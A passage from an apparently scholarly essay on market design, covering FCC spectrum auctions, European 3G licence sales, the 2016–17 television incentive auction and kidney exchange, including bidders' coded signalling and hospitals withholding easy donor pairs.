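The result surprised Goeree and colleagues, who had expected auctions to work best when bidders could choose any package. They attribute it to the threshold problem. With a few fixed packages, regional bidders could see how much more they needed to bid between them to beat the national bid. This was much harder to see when bidders chose their own packages, and those auctions took 20 percent more rounds.

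The evidence for package bidding in general was weaker than it looks in the table. The free-choice format did better than no packages, but the comparison used five sessions of each and the difference was not statistically significant. The tiered format did beat both of the others by a statistically significant margin. Supporters of package bidding also could not give sceptics the data from some earlier experiments to re-examine, because it had gone missing.

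The experiments also showed that package-bidding software could let bidding loop. Suppose the leading bid is 30 for licences A, B and C together, and three other firms have bid 29 for A and B, for A and C, and for B and C. To tell firms what to bid next, the program prices each licence at 10, a third of the winning bid. With a minimum increment of 3 per licence, a new bid on any two must reach 26, so the three losing firms can resubmit their bids of 29 for ever without changing the result. Raising the increment to 6 lifts the minimum to 32 and stops the loop. Another loop appeared if the program discarded old losing bids, because small bidders could then keep moving from licence to licence without ever challenging the package bid. Keeping all past bids prevents this, but a firm may then find itself winning with a bid it made long ago.

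Prices could also go wrong when licences differed in size. A package bid often exceeds the sum of the best single bids, and the program has to spread the difference over the licences in the package. In the laboratory each licence counted as one unit, so an equal division did no harm and the participants could not have discovered its fault. In a real auction, a package might contain New York and a small rural area. If the package bid beat the best single bids by $10 million, equal shares would add $5 million to the price of each licence, and the local firm bidding on the rural area would have to give up. Goeree and colleagues therefore warned that a real auction should divide the difference according to the licences' size.

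### Demand reduction and coded bids

The first large mobile-phone auction opened in December 1994 with 30 bidders and ended the following March with more than $7 billion in winning bids. Most of its 51 regions had two licences for sale, known as the A and B blocks. Despite the high total, many of the larger firms had found that they could do better by bidding for fewer licences than they wanted.

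A simple example shows why a firm may settle for fewer licences than it wants. Two firms compete for two identical licences in an ascending auction, and each values a second licence as much as the first. One firm values each licence at 60. It believes that its rival will bid up to its true value for one licence, and that this value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. If the firm settles for one licence immediately, the auction ends at a price near zero and it gains about 60. If it holds out for both, it wins them only when the rival's value is below 60, and it must pay that value for each. Its average gain is then 60²/100, or 36. More generally, a firm with value *v* up to 100 gains about *v* by settling for one licence and an average of *v*²/100 by holding out for both, so settling is always at least as good.

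Economists call this demand reduction. Cramton and Schwartz (1999) use the same example in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* to show that open bidding can make it worse. In a sealed-bid version, honest bidding for both licences is also an equilibrium, meaning neither firm gains by departing from it alone. In the open version, under fairly mild assumptions, only the low-price outcome remains, because each firm can see the other give way and end the auction at once. The seller then earns almost nothing, and each firm gets one licence even if one firm values both licences more than the other does.

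Firms also had to settle who would get which of dozens of different licences, but the law forbade them to discuss it, so they used the auction instead. American Portable Telecommunications (APT), part of the TDS group, had been ending its bids in 837, which spells TDS on a telephone keypad. WirelessCo, a consortium led by Sprint, was competing with APT for San Francisco, and in round 95 it topped APT's bid there with one ending in 838. Two rounds later WirelessCo withdrew its standing bids on Tampa and Houston. APT moved into both cities and stopped bidding on San Francisco. Nobody outside the two companies can be sure what they meant, but it looks very much like a trade. The withdrawal rule was meant to let firms drop licences they no longer wanted after failing to win the rest of a bundle, but it had apparently also let them make offers to each other.

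Cramton and Schwartz studied the practice in a later auction, held from August 1996 to January 1997, which sold 1,479 smaller licences in the D, E and F blocks. US West and a smaller company, McLeod, were bidding against each other for Rochester, Minnesota, which the FCC had numbered market 378. In round 59 US West bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod held the standing bid of $287,000. McLeod bid $345,000 to get Waterloo back, then bid on Rochester again. US West answered with a bid of $62,378 on another of McLeod's markets, Marshalltown, and won Rochester for $1,059,000.

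The digits made signaling convenient, but bidders could signal without them. When NextWave kept outbidding NorthCoast in Canton, Ohio, NorthCoast bid on Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which NextWave had held undisturbed for about a hundred rounds. NextWave paid $256,000 more to recover Harrisburg, and NorthCoast won Canton.

To find such cases, Cramton and Schwartz had a program search all 23,157 bids for a firm that lost a licence to a rival and just afterwards bid against that rival in a market it had shown no recent interest in. The program returned 559 candidates. They checked these by hand, discarded the ambiguous ones and kept 37 bouts of signalling, of which 19 succeeded. Six of the 153 bidders did most of the signalling. They won about 40 percent of the spectrum, measured by population, and on the D and E blocks they paid $2.50 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34.

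The effect on revenue is harder to measure. Prices were not noticeably lower in the markets where signalling succeeded, but Cramton and Schwartz give two reasons why this doesn't show that signalling was harmless. Firms signal where competition is fierce, so prices in those markets would otherwise have been high. And once a firm is known to retaliate, its rivals may avoid bidding against it in other markets, just as the threat of a price war can keep prices high without a war. The six firms did pay less, even after adjustment for differences between markets, but they may also have been better bidders in other ways, so signalling may not explain the whole gap.

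In 1997 the FCC fined one of the six, Mercury PCS, $650,000. According to Cramton and Schwartz's slides, *Collusive Bidding Lessons from the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, the fine was for 13 coded bids, and the FCC later dropped it because bidders had not had enough notice that such bids were forbidden. It was more effective to change the rules so that firms had to choose their bids from a short list of amounts, which removed the spare digits. Firms could still retaliate without using digits as long as the FCC published the bidders' names.

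Porter and Smith (2006), in *FCC Spectrum Auction Design*, reviewed the FCC's first twelve years of auctions and were not surprised by any of this. Giberson, in *FCC Auction Design*, quotes their reply that these behaviours "had been observed many times in laboratory experiments". Porter and Smith are experimentalists who had long argued for package auctions, so they had an interest in saying so, but the point is serious. If they are right, the failure lay less in the limits of laboratory experiments than in what officials chose to test and which results they used. Still, it would be a stretch to suppose that earlier experiments had predicted the coded bids, because much of the older work on collusion found it effective where participants could talk between rounds, which the FCC's bidders could not do.

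### Winners who did not pay

The C block auction opened in December 1995 and was limited to small businesses and certain other favoured bidders. Congress wanted such firms to have a chance, so the FCC let them pay 10 percent down and the rest over ten years at low interest. The auction drew 255 bidders and ended in May 1996, after 184 rounds, with winning bids of about $10 billion. The A and B licences for the same territory had sold for about 40 percent as much per person.

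Part of that difference reflected stronger competition and less demand reduction, but the credit terms probably explain a lot of it. Suppose a licence will be worth either 150 or 40, with equal chances, so that it is worth 95 on average. A firm that must pay in full shouldn't bid 100, but a firm that pays only 10 down reasonably can. It pays the rest and gains 50 if the licence is worth 150, and defaults and loses its 10 if the licence is worth 40, so it gains 20 on average. The auction then favours whoever is most willing to gamble or has the least to lose in bankruptcy.

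NextWave, a new company, bid $4.7 billion for 63 licences. After telecoms shares fell, the company could not raise the money and filed for bankruptcy in June 1998. Two other large winners, Pocket Communications and General Wireless, had already filed. The FCC cancelled NextWave's licences and in January 2001 auctioned them again for about $16 billion. But in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law did not allow the FCC to cancel them for non-payment, so the new winners did not receive them. Much of the spectrum went unused for years while the courts decided who owned it.

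Australia's 1993 satellite-television auction had shown that winners may abandon their bids when doing so costs them little. The FCC had partly addressed this risk by requiring deposits and penalising withdrawals, but the instalment plan undid much of that protection. The plan came from a policy of helping small firms, while the Caltech experiments had concentrated on the bidding rules.

### Similar auctions in Europe

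In 2000 several European governments sold licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phones, with very different results. Britain had four mobile operators and at first expected to sell four licences. Its advisers, led by the economists Ken Binmore and Paul Klemperer, feared that newcomers would not bother to bid against the established firms. They designed an ascending auction that ended in a round of sealed bids, where a newcomer might win by surprise. The design performed well in laboratory tests. The government then found room for a fifth licence and reserved one for a newcomer, so the advisers switched to a purely ascending auction. Each firm could win only one licence, which ruled out demand reduction. Thirteen firms bid over 150 rounds, and the government raised £22.5 billion, or about €650 per inhabitant.

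The Netherlands also offered five licences in its ascending auction in July, but it had five established operators. The strongest foreign companies partnered with those operators instead of bidding against them. The only newcomer to bid was Versatel, a weak competitor. It dropped out after a rival, Telfort, sent it a letter threatening to sue for damages if it kept bidding. Telfort argued that Versatel could not win and was only driving up the price. The Dutch government raised less than €3 billion, about €170 per inhabitant, when it had expected nearly €10 billion.

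Switzerland did even worse, raising about €20 per inhabitant. Nine firms had signed up to bid for its four licences, but in the last days before the sale they merged their bids until only four bidders remained, and each got a licence at the reserve price.

Investors' enthusiasm for mobile phones faded during 2000, which surely hurt the Swiss sale that December. It can't explain the low revenue in the Dutch sale, because Germany raised about €615 per inhabitant a month later. Klemperer attributed most of the difference to whether newcomers thought it worth bidding. Laboratory tests are poorly suited to detecting this problem because the experimenter recruits the bidders, tells them what the licences are worth and pays them for coming. They never have to decide whether to enter, and they can't merge in the week before the auction.

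### The dispute over credit

The American auctions became famous as a triumph of economics. McAfee and colleagues, two of whom had helped to design them, credit modern game theory and note that governments around the world have sold more than $100 billion of spectrum by these methods. The credit is partly deserved, because theorists proposed the simultaneous format and the activity rule, a combination no experimenter had arrived at first. But the money is weak evidence for the theory, since revenue depends so much on how many firms bid and what they think of the mobile-phone business.

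Philosophers of science give more credit to the experiments. Guala (2001), in *Building economic machines*, treats the auction as engineering, in which the experimenters got a particular machine to work rather than confirming a general theory. Morett (2019), in *How To Build An Auction Machine*, similarly describes the theorists' design as a blueprint and the experiments as supplying its missing data.

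Alexandrova develops the argument with a simple auction model. Two firms bid for one item, the winner pays its own bid, and each firm's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. If the rival bids half its value, a firm with value *v* that bids *b*, up to 50, has a 2*b*/100 chance of winning and gains *v* − *b* if it wins. Its expected gain is highest at *b* = *v*/2, so both firms bid half their values. The model suggests that making winners pay their own bids causes firms to bid below their values. It does not establish when this happens with real firms, which are not perfectly rational and whose values follow no known pattern. On Alexandrova's account, the model provides an incomplete claim: in some situation, this rule causes this behaviour. Experimenters complete it by finding actual conditions in which the effect appears, and these may be quite different from the model's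 assumptions. Their findings hold for the rules and software they tested, but may fail if one part changes, because the parts affect each other.

The historian of economics Edward Nik-Khah has a less flattering explanation. He argues, as quoted in Santos and Rodrigues (2009), that the evidence does not support the "widespread impression" that game theory dictated the format. He stresses that most of the theorists were working for telephone companies, which had billions of dollars at stake in the rules. This could have affected the format, since Pacific Bell's parent company, for instance, mainly wanted licences in California and had little reason to welcome package bids that would help a national rival. Guala replied that theoretical and experimental considerations did help the simultaneous auction defeat the package auction, but conceded that the two accounts were largely complementary.

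The two explanations seem compatible. Commercial interests help explain which designs reached the FCC with expert backing, and the experiments help explain why the chosen design ran without breaking down. Santos and Rodrigues examined a stronger claim, that economists can make their theories true by building markets to match them, and found that the FCC auctions do not support it. The coded bids and the defaults are also hard to reconcile with it.

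If Guala and Alexandrova are right, each change to the rules needs new tests, because evidence about the old combination of rules may not apply to the new one. According to Giberson, Porter and Smith complained that the FCC added untested rules to curb strategic bidding and speed up its auctions.

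## The 2016–17 auction that bought back television spectrum

By 2010, phone companies wanted more spectrum than the FCC had available to sell. Television stations occupied some of the best frequencies, although only about 10 percent of American households with a television still watched over the air. The FCC proposed to pay some stations to stop broadcasting, move the rest to other channels, and sell the vacated frequencies. Congress authorised this "incentive auction" in 2012, and bidding ran from March 2016 to March 2017.

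Simply buying out the stations would probably have failed. A phone company can use a band only once every station has left it, so each owner could have held out for a fortune. Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov (2017), in *Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction*, credit the solution to Evan Kwerel of the FCC. It was politically impossible to cancel the licence of a station on channel 48, but the FCC could move that station to channel 24 if the station there agreed to sell. Stations on low channels then competed with stations on high ones to be bought out, and no single owner could block the plan. (Ausubel helped design the auction and his company built its software, so this is an insider's account.)

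The FCC ran the auction in stages. It set a target for how much spectrum to clear, found out what the stations would charge, and then took bids from phone companies. If those bids did not cover the cost, it lowered the target and tried again.

Moving stations is difficult because neighbouring stations on the same channel, and often on adjacent channels, interfere with each other. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FCC's list of forbidden combinations had about 2.3 million entries for the amount of spectrum it eventually cleared.

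### A price that only falls

Doraszelski and colleagues explain the buying half with an example of three stations. Suppose A, B and C have different owners and only one channel is left for them. Staying on the air is worth 100 to A's owner, 500 to B's and 300 to C's. The FCC opens by offering each owner 900 to stop broadcasting. All three accept, and the FCC lowers its offer in small steps. When the offer drops below 500, B's owner refuses, and B gets the channel for good. A and C no longer fit, so the FCC has to buy them. It freezes the price at about 500 each and pays about 1,000 in total for two stations that were together worth 400 to their owners.

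In the real auction, each station's offer was a base price multiplied by a score. The base price began at $900 and fell each round by 5 percent or $9, whichever was more. The score depended on how many viewers the station reached and how many other stations it could interfere with. It was proportional to the square root of the product of the two, so, all else equal, a station with four times the viewers got twice the offer. The highest score was one million, so the largest opening offer was $900 million.

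An owner with one station needs to know very little to bid well. If C's owner is offered 600 for a station worth 300 to her, she should accept, because she may end up selling at a profit and can still refuse a later offer, whereas refusing now gains her nothing. Once the offer falls below 300, she should refuse, because it will never rise and a sale could only lose her money. She doesn't have to understand the scores or guess what the other owners will do. The doctors' match is harder for its participants, who must trust an argument about the whole procedure, and many of them evidently don't.

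The falling price also hid the lowest amount a winner would have accepted. A's owner would have sold for 100, but nobody learns that. The FCC therefore avoided the kind of headlines that New Zealand's second-price tenders had produced.

However, the argument for honest bidding covers only an owner with one station and one decision. Most of the stations broadcast on ultra-high frequencies (UHF), and the FCC also let them take a smaller payment to move to the less desirable very high frequencies (VHF). Ausubel and colleagues explain that an owner who wanted to move could sometimes get a better price by first bidding to go off the air. But if the price froze before the owner switched to bidding for a move, the station would have to close.

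### Checking that the stations still fit

Before the FCC could lower a station's offer, it had to be sure that the station would still have a channel if its owner refused. This meant checking that the station could fit alongside every station that had already left the auction, rearranging their channels if necessary. No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly, and the auction needed hundreds of thousands of such checks.

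The FCC used a purpose-built solver called SATFC, which ran eight search methods in parallel and had 60 seconds for each check. If it ran out of time, the FCC treated the station as one that did not fit and froze its price. A timeout therefore could not leave a station without a channel, but it could make the government overpay for a station or buy one it did not need. In the example, if the solver had timed out when C's price was 800, even though C could use the empty channel, the price would have frozen there and C would have received 300 more.

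### Simulated auctions

A realistic laboratory test of this auction would have needed about a thousand station owners bidding for months. *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, by Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, notes that no laboratory data on the auction seemed to exist and that realistic experiments would have been very hard to run. The selling half could be tested in a laboratory, however, and *A Computational and Experimental Examination of the FCC Incentive Auction* did so with human participants. It found that the selling half did worse on efficiency and revenue than the FCC's older format. For the buying half, the FCC relied on theory and on its own simulations, most of which it never published.

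The most detailed public comparisons appeared after the auction. In *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum*, Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2017) simulated 218 stations around New York, few enough for a computer to find the best possible solution. When all stations had equal scores, the stations that the clock auction took off the air were worth only about 5 percent more than those removed in the best solution. With a crude solver that never rearranged stations it had already placed, the auction cost 1.73 times as much. In the simulations, the FCC's scores cut payments to 69 percent of what they would have been with equal scores.

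The later study covered the whole country. It assigned each station a value, ran two versions of the auction on the same values, and usually repeated this 50 times. It compared total payments to stations and the total value of the stations that closed or moved to a worse band.

Nobody knows what a station is worth to its owner, so the analysis used two models. The first, from Doraszelski and colleagues, used the higher of two estimates for each station, its value as a business or the value of its licence and tower alone. The second estimated stations' value per person reached from the actual bids, which the FCC released two years after the auction. The first model predicted that nearly every UHF station would take part, and the second predicted that 60 percent would. The actual figure was 64 percent.

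| Change to the auction | Payments (values from finances) | Payments (values from bids) | Value lost (values from finances) | Value lost (values from bids) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the VHF bands out | +23% | +32% | +5% | +12% |
| Four stages instead of one | +50% | +19% | +26% | +14% |
| Equal scores for all stations | nearly +50% | −12% | about +25% | −6% |

The solver was worth the effort. In simulations, replacing it with the best off-the-shelf alternative raised both payments and lost value by 22 to 45 percent, depending on the value model and on whether the VHF bands were included. Newman and Leyton-Brown helped build the solver, so they had an interest in this result, but it held in every simulation and their code is public.

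The FCC used scores to offer less to stations with fewer viewers, expecting their owners to settle for less, and a coalition of those owners fought the rule. Under the first value model, the rule appears to have saved a great deal of money, as the New York study found using the same model, but under the second it appears to have raised costs slightly. The second model could only be built from the auction's bids, so a careful simulation beforehand could easily have given officials too much confidence in the scores.

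The apparent savings from the VHF bands also depend on the simulation's assumption that owners always take whichever offer is best at that moment. Real owners could have reason to bid differently when the VHF option is available, and no one has worked out what their best strategy would be.

### What the auction achieved

The FCC began with a target of 126 megahertz (MHz), or 21 television channels, and needed four stages to find an amount of spectrum that the phone companies would pay for.

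| Stage | Spectrum to clear | Stations' price | Phone companies' bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

The FCC sold licences for 70 of the 84 MHz and left the other 14 for unlicensed use. Ausubel and colleagues put the payments to stations at $10.05 billion and the proceeds from phone companies at $19.31 billion after discounts for some bidders. More than $7 billion went to the Treasury. Of the 2,194 eligible stations, 145 went off the air and 30 moved to a lower band. The FCC finished reassigning channels to the others in 2020.

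Ausubel and colleagues argue that the auction cleared exactly the efficient amount of spectrum, because the next step up would have cost $30 billion more, which is more than the phone companies bid for everything they bought. This argument is not quite convincing, because a higher frozen price mostly moves money from the government to station owners, so payments can rise much faster than the value of the stations that close. In simulations by Doraszelski and colleagues, the government cleared 126 MHz by paying $22.5 billion for stations worth only $4.2 billion to their owners.

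The biggest surprise was that only one of the four national phone companies, T-Mobile, kept bidding to the end. Sprint stayed out, Verizon registered but never bid, and AT&T tried to withdraw during the first stage. As in the European 3G auctions, the outcome depended heavily on which companies chose to compete, and the rules could influence that choice but not determine it.

In retrospect, the first stage also wasted time. Payments to stations with frozen prices passed $50 billion in its first round, but the FCC continued the buying half of the auction for a month before learning that phone companies would pay only $23.1 billion. Newman and colleagues tested a simple alternative in which the phone companies bid first and the FCC stops buying as soon as the cost exceeds their bids. In simulations without the VHF bands, this cost at most about 1 percent more than if the FCC had known the right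 target in advance. The FCC's method was new, and outsiders had said little about it beforehand.

### Owners with more than one station

Suppose that A and C in the earlier example have the same owner. If she bids honestly on both, she sells them for 500 each and makes a profit of 600. But she can keep C out of the auction. C then takes the only channel, and A and B freeze immediately at 900. Her profit on A alone is 800. The FCC still buys two stations, but it pays 1,800 instead of 1,000. Bidders in the 1990s did the same thing as buyers when they asked for fewer licences to keep prices down.

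Withholding a station works best when that station has a low score and is worth keeping, and the station for sale has a high score, because the score multiplies the rise in the base price.

Between 2011 and 2015, three investment firms, LocusPoint, NRJ and OTA, bought 48 UHF stations for at least $380 million. Newspapers reported that the firms planned to resell the stations in the auction. OTA bought 11 stations around Pittsburgh. The FCC limited how many stations a company could own in one area, but the limit was meant to protect competition for advertising and exempted low-power stations, which made up 33 of the 48 the firms bought.

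The firms sold 19 stations in the auction and another 26 soon afterwards, mostly for less than they had paid. OTA had spent $79 million on 23 stations and received $441 million for ten of them. Doraszelski and colleagues consider the unsold stations consistent with deliberate withholding. But their simulations predict the three firms would have sold about 19 stations whether they bid honestly or strategically, so the number sold is weak evidence by itself.

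To estimate the cost, Doraszelski and colleagues let each owner with several stations in one market either bid honestly or withhold some of them. They searched for combinations of strategies in which no owner could gain by changing only its own. Withholding raised total payments by 13.5 percent at the final target of 84 MHz and by 42.4 percent at the initial target of 126 MHz. Owners of single stations gained almost as much as the others, because they received the higher prices too. Withholding about 29 stations nationwide was enough to produce the increase at the final target. The investment firms were a small part of the problem, since most of the companies with several stations had owned them for years.

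These percentages are uncertain. Doraszelski and colleagues' earlier working paper gave a range of 7.0 to 20.7 percent. The published model predicts total payments of $2.8 billion at the final target, but the FCC paid $10.1 billion. Using the real list of participating stations raises the prediction to only $4.8 billion. The model also leaves out owners who might withhold a station in one city to raise prices in another, so it may understate the effect. On the other hand, it assumes that owners know what their rivals' stations are worth.

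Ausubel and colleagues replied to an earlier version that withholding is risky, since an owner can't see which other stations are still bidding and may give up a sale and gain nothing. But they thought OTA might have withheld stations in several markets, including Pittsburgh, where it sold five of its 11, and that NRJ might have done so in Los Angeles and San Francisco. The designers had tried to make the auction strategically simple only for owners of single stations, because they could not do so for everyone.

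The simulations by Newman and colleagues could not have revealed this weakness because every simulated owner treated each station separately. Doraszelski and colleagues found it because they programmed owners to consider withholding stations. Even their simulation used a fixed list of owners, whereas investors had started buying stations years before the auction opened.

Their first public version appeared during the auction, too late to affect the rules. Publishing it earlier might have helped, since they estimate that restricting which stations an owner could withdraw would have removed 71 to 89 percent of the extra cost. But investors who knew about that restriction might have bought different stations.

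## Kidney exchange

Like the incentive auction, kidney exchange uses a computer to find compatible combinations, and some participants gain by holding something back. It serves patients with kidney failure who have a relative or friend willing to donate a kidney to them. Without the exchange, these patients would stay on dialysis, in which a machine filters their blood several times a week, and wait years for a kidney from someone who has died. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) puts the American waiting list at almost 100,000 people, of whom about 8,000 a year die or become too sick for a transplant. Almost every country forbids paying donors.

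Many willing donors can't give to the person they want to help. A patient with type O blood needs a type O kidney. Type A and type B patients can take their own type or O, and AB patients can take any. Patients may also have antibodies that would attack the donor's tissue, and doctors call those with many such antibodies highly sensitised. The three patients below all have donors whose kidneys they can't use:

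| Patient | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa | O | A |
| Sam | A | B |
| Tara | B | O |

Tara can't take her donor's kidney, even though her blood type is no obstacle, because he is the father of her child and pregnancy left her with antibodies against his tissue. In a two-way exchange, Tara's donor gives a kidney to Sam, and Sam's donor gives one to Tara. A three-way exchange helps Rosa too. Tara's donor gives to Rosa, Rosa's donor gives to Sam, and Sam's donor gives to Tara.

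Nobody can sign a binding contract to donate an organ, so a donor could back out once their own patient had a kidney. Hospitals therefore do all the operations in an exchange at once. Abraham, Blum and Sandholm estimate in *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets* that a three-way exchange takes 9 to 18 doctors, about 12 nurses and almost six operating rooms. Programmes usually limit exchanges to three donor-patient pairs.

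An altruistic donor, who offers a kidney to a stranger and has no patient in the pool, can start a chain. If Tara and her donor were not in the pool, a type O altruistic donor could give to Rosa, Rosa's donor could give to Sam, and Sam's donor could give to a type B patient on the waiting list. These operations can be weeks apart because every pair receives a kidney before it gives one. If Rosa's donor backed out, Sam would lose the promised kidney but still have a donor to offer in another exchange.

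### Larger pools and the limits of software

Kidney exchange was introduced largely without laboratory experiments, probably because the number of possible transplants depends heavily on biology, which designers could simulate from patient data. In theoretical work, Roth, Sönmez and Ünver found that three-way exchanges would add many transplants but longer ones would add few. *Operation Frames and Clubs in Kidney Exchange* (2017) describes how programmes began with two-way exchanges and later added three-way exchanges and chains.

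In simulations by Abraham and colleagues, two-way exchanges alone could serve 40 patients on average in pools of 100, and exchanges of any length could serve 53. In pools of 10,000, the figures were about 5,470 and 5,590. A larger pool can therefore serve a bigger share of its patients, and allowing longer exchanges adds little.

The number of possible exchanges grows much faster than the pool of patients. A hundred patients had about 2,800 possible two-way and three-way exchanges, and 5,000 patients had about 360 million. The standard commercial solver, CPLEX, had to hold all of these exchanges in memory. On a computer with one gigabyte of memory, it failed on five of ten simulated pools of 900 patients and on all ten pools of 1,000.

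Abraham and colleagues avoided this problem with a program that leaves out most of the possible exchanges. Suppose four pairs stand in a row, and each can swap only with its neighbours. The program might start with two swaps, pair 1 with pair 2 and pair 3 with pair 4, which give four transplants. It then assigns each pair a value, here one transplant. The missing swap, between pairs 2 and 3, would produce two transplants, which is no more than the combined value of those pairs, so adding it can't improve the result. Whenever a missing exchange is worth more than the combined value of its pairs, the program adds it and solves the problem again. This method cleared simulated pools of 10,000 patients. The Alliance for Paired Donation, an American exchange, adopted it in December 2006, and according to *Kidney Exchange with Dual Donors* (2026), large programmes across the United States, Britain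 and Europe now use optimisation methods of this family.

Simulation had exposed the memory limit early, and real pools stayed far below 10,000. The National Kidney Registry, the largest American platform, took in roughly 530 pairs and altruistic donors a year between 2012 and 2014. The simulated pools were also unrealistic in that every patient who needed an exchange joined and every planned transplant went ahead, although Abraham and colleagues knew that last-minute tests would stop some transplants.

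### Matches that never reach surgery

After the computer proposes a match, doctors review the donor and run a crossmatch, a test of whether the patient's antibodies attack the donor's cells. Most proposals in the American national pilot fail at this point. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which manages the country's transplant system, has run the pilot since 2010. *A Feasibility-Seeking Approach to Two-stage Robust Optimization in Kidney Exchange* (2022) cites a failure rate of 93 percent for 2010 to 2012. *Impact of Pre-Screening on OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program* (Booker, Leishman and colleagues, 2021) found that from 2015 to 2019 hospitals refused 47 percent of matches and accepted another 43.5 percent that then fell through because of a refusal elsewhere in the exchange. Only 9.5 percent led to a transplant. *A Decennial Summary of the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation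 Pilot Program* (Gauntt and Toll, 2022) reports that the pilot produced 366 transplants in its first ten years.

Hospitals refused matches partly for medical reasons. Leishman, Stewart and colleagues (2015), in *Reasons for Match Offer Refusals and Efforts to Reduce Them*, studied 332 matches that failed in 2014. Hospitals had refused 160 of them, about a third because of crossmatch problems and another third because of the donor's age, medical history or similar concerns. About a fifth of the refusals were for reasons related to the patient, most often a competing offer from another exchange programme.

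The pilot's high failure rate is not typical of kidney exchange, even in the United States. NHSBT's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2025) says that 71 percent of the transplants identified by Britain's scheme between April 2021 and March 2025 (810 transplants) went ahead. Britain has a single national scheme, so patients there can't get offers from a rival one. Agarwal and colleagues had no records of refusals at the American National Kidney Registry, but their simulation best matched the registry's results when a fifth of the proposals reaching each of two checks failed, so that 64 percent passed both.

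One refusal stops every transplant in a two-way or three-way exchange. Suppose each planned transplant has a 60 percent chance of passing the checks, independently of the others. A two-way exchange then goes ahead 36 percent of the time and yields 0.72 transplants on average. A three-way exchange goes ahead 21.6 percent of the time and yields 0.65. Software that maximises the number of planned transplants would choose the three-way exchange and produce fewer on average. A chain of three yields 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216, or about 1.18, because the transplants before the first failure still go ahead. Half the matches in the American pilot were three-way exchanges.

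*Position-Indexed Formulations for Kidney Exchange* (2016) describes a remedy called failure-aware matching, which assigns each possible transplant a chance of success and maximises the expected number of transplants that take place. The pilot's managers were considering this method in 2015. *A Feasibility-Seeking Approach* instead proposes choosing matches that leave the best options for repair after the worst plausible set of cancellations.

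Hospitals can also screen possible donors before the matching algorithm runs. *Improving Policy-Constrained Kidney Exchange via Pre-Screening* (2020) found in computer experiments that checking about ten potential transplants in advance more than doubled the quality of the final match. Those experiments assumed that the chances of failure were known and that nobody behaved strategically. In the pilot, 11.4 percent of the matches hospitals had accepted in advance led to transplants, compared with 7.2 percent of unscreened ones. Screening was optional for most patients, so more diligent hospitals may account for part of the difference. UNOS also sent hospitals reminders to screen and tightened its tissue-testing rules. Gauntt and Toll saw improvements right after such changes, but the success rate stayed around 10 percent.

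Chains with operations spread over time have the best record of adoption. One early chain produced ten transplants over eight months, and chains came to supply about 90 percent of the Registry's transplants. *Kidney Exchange and the Alliance for Paired Donation* estimates that chains increased exchange transplants by more than 10 percent, and the share of very highly sensitised patients who got a kidney by more than 50 percent. However, a chain's length overstates how many transplants it adds. Most of the Registry's chains had four or five transplants, but Agarwal and colleagues estimate that one more type O altruistic donor adds only 1.74 transplants, because many patients in a chain could have found a kidney through an ordinary exchange.

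### Hospitals that keep their easy pairs

Early theory treated patients and their surgeons as the participants. Ashlagi and Roth (2011), in *Individual Rationality and Participation in Large Scale, Multi-Hospital Kidney Exchange*, pointed out that hospitals had become participants too as programmes grew, and that some had begun to arrange easy exchanges themselves and enrol only the pairs they could not match. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver had shown in 2005 that hospitals might have reason to do this, but the people who set up the first multi-hospital platforms assumed that a hospital would enrol all its pairs or none.

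Suppose Tara and Uma are patients at North Hospital, and Rosa and Sam are patients elsewhere. Uma, like Sam, has type A blood and a type B donor. If North enrols both its pairs, the platform can arrange three transplants. Tara and Rosa are sure of a kidney, but Sam and Uma both need the only type A kidney, which comes from Rosa's donor. If the platform chooses between Sam and Uma at random, North can expect 1.5 transplants. If North keeps both pairs off the platform and swaps their donors itself, it gets two. Rosa and Sam then get nothing, because Sam's type B donor can't give to Rosa, and the total falls from three to two.

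Agarwal and colleagues give a similar example with real probabilities. A hospital has two type A patients with type O donors, and can perform two transplants by swapping the donors internally. Each pair has an 80 percent chance of a match at the Registry, so enrolling both gives the hospital an expected 1.6 transplants. But the two pairs would add about 2.7 transplants to the Registry's total, since their donors could help type O patients, who can take no other type.

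A platform can't see the pairs that a hospital keeps back, just as outsiders can't see the test results that an AI company leaves unpublished. But completed transplants are recorded. Between 2008 and 2014, 62 percent of American exchange transplants took place within a single hospital and outside the three national platforms. In those exchanges, 22.8 percent of type O donors gave to patients with other blood types, compared with 6.5 percent at the Registry. Hardly any of those patients were highly sensitised, a condition that might have justified using a type O kidney.

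To estimate the cost, Agarwal and colleagues simulated how many transplants the Registry would produce per donor if it were larger or smaller:

| Scale | Donors a year | Transplants per donor |
|---|---|---|
| Median hospital | 9 | 0.16 |
| Largest single-hospital programme | 109 | 0.42 |
| National Kidney Registry | about 530 | 0.51 |
| Twice the Registry | about 1,070 | 0.55 |

At these rates, the median hospital loses about three transplants a year by working alone (nine donors times the difference between 0.51 and 0.16). Across all hospitals, the loss is about 500 a year, compared with about 800 exchange transplants the country performed annually. This estimate assumes that every hospital has a mix of patients like the Registry's and makes its internal matches in isolation. With more cautious assumptions, the loss is still about 240. The data are old, ending in 2014. One of the economists,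 Itai Ashlagi, had written matching software for several platforms.

Withholding does not explain all of the loss. Small hospitals have the fewest chances to match patients internally, but they were the least likely to join the Registry. Cost is a likely reason. The Registry charged about $10,000 a year and $4,000 per transplant, and enrolment also required more testing and paperwork. A transplant is worth about $1.1 million to society, but a hospital receives only $100,000 to $160,000 for it and keeps much less as profit.

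### Guarantees, points and mandates

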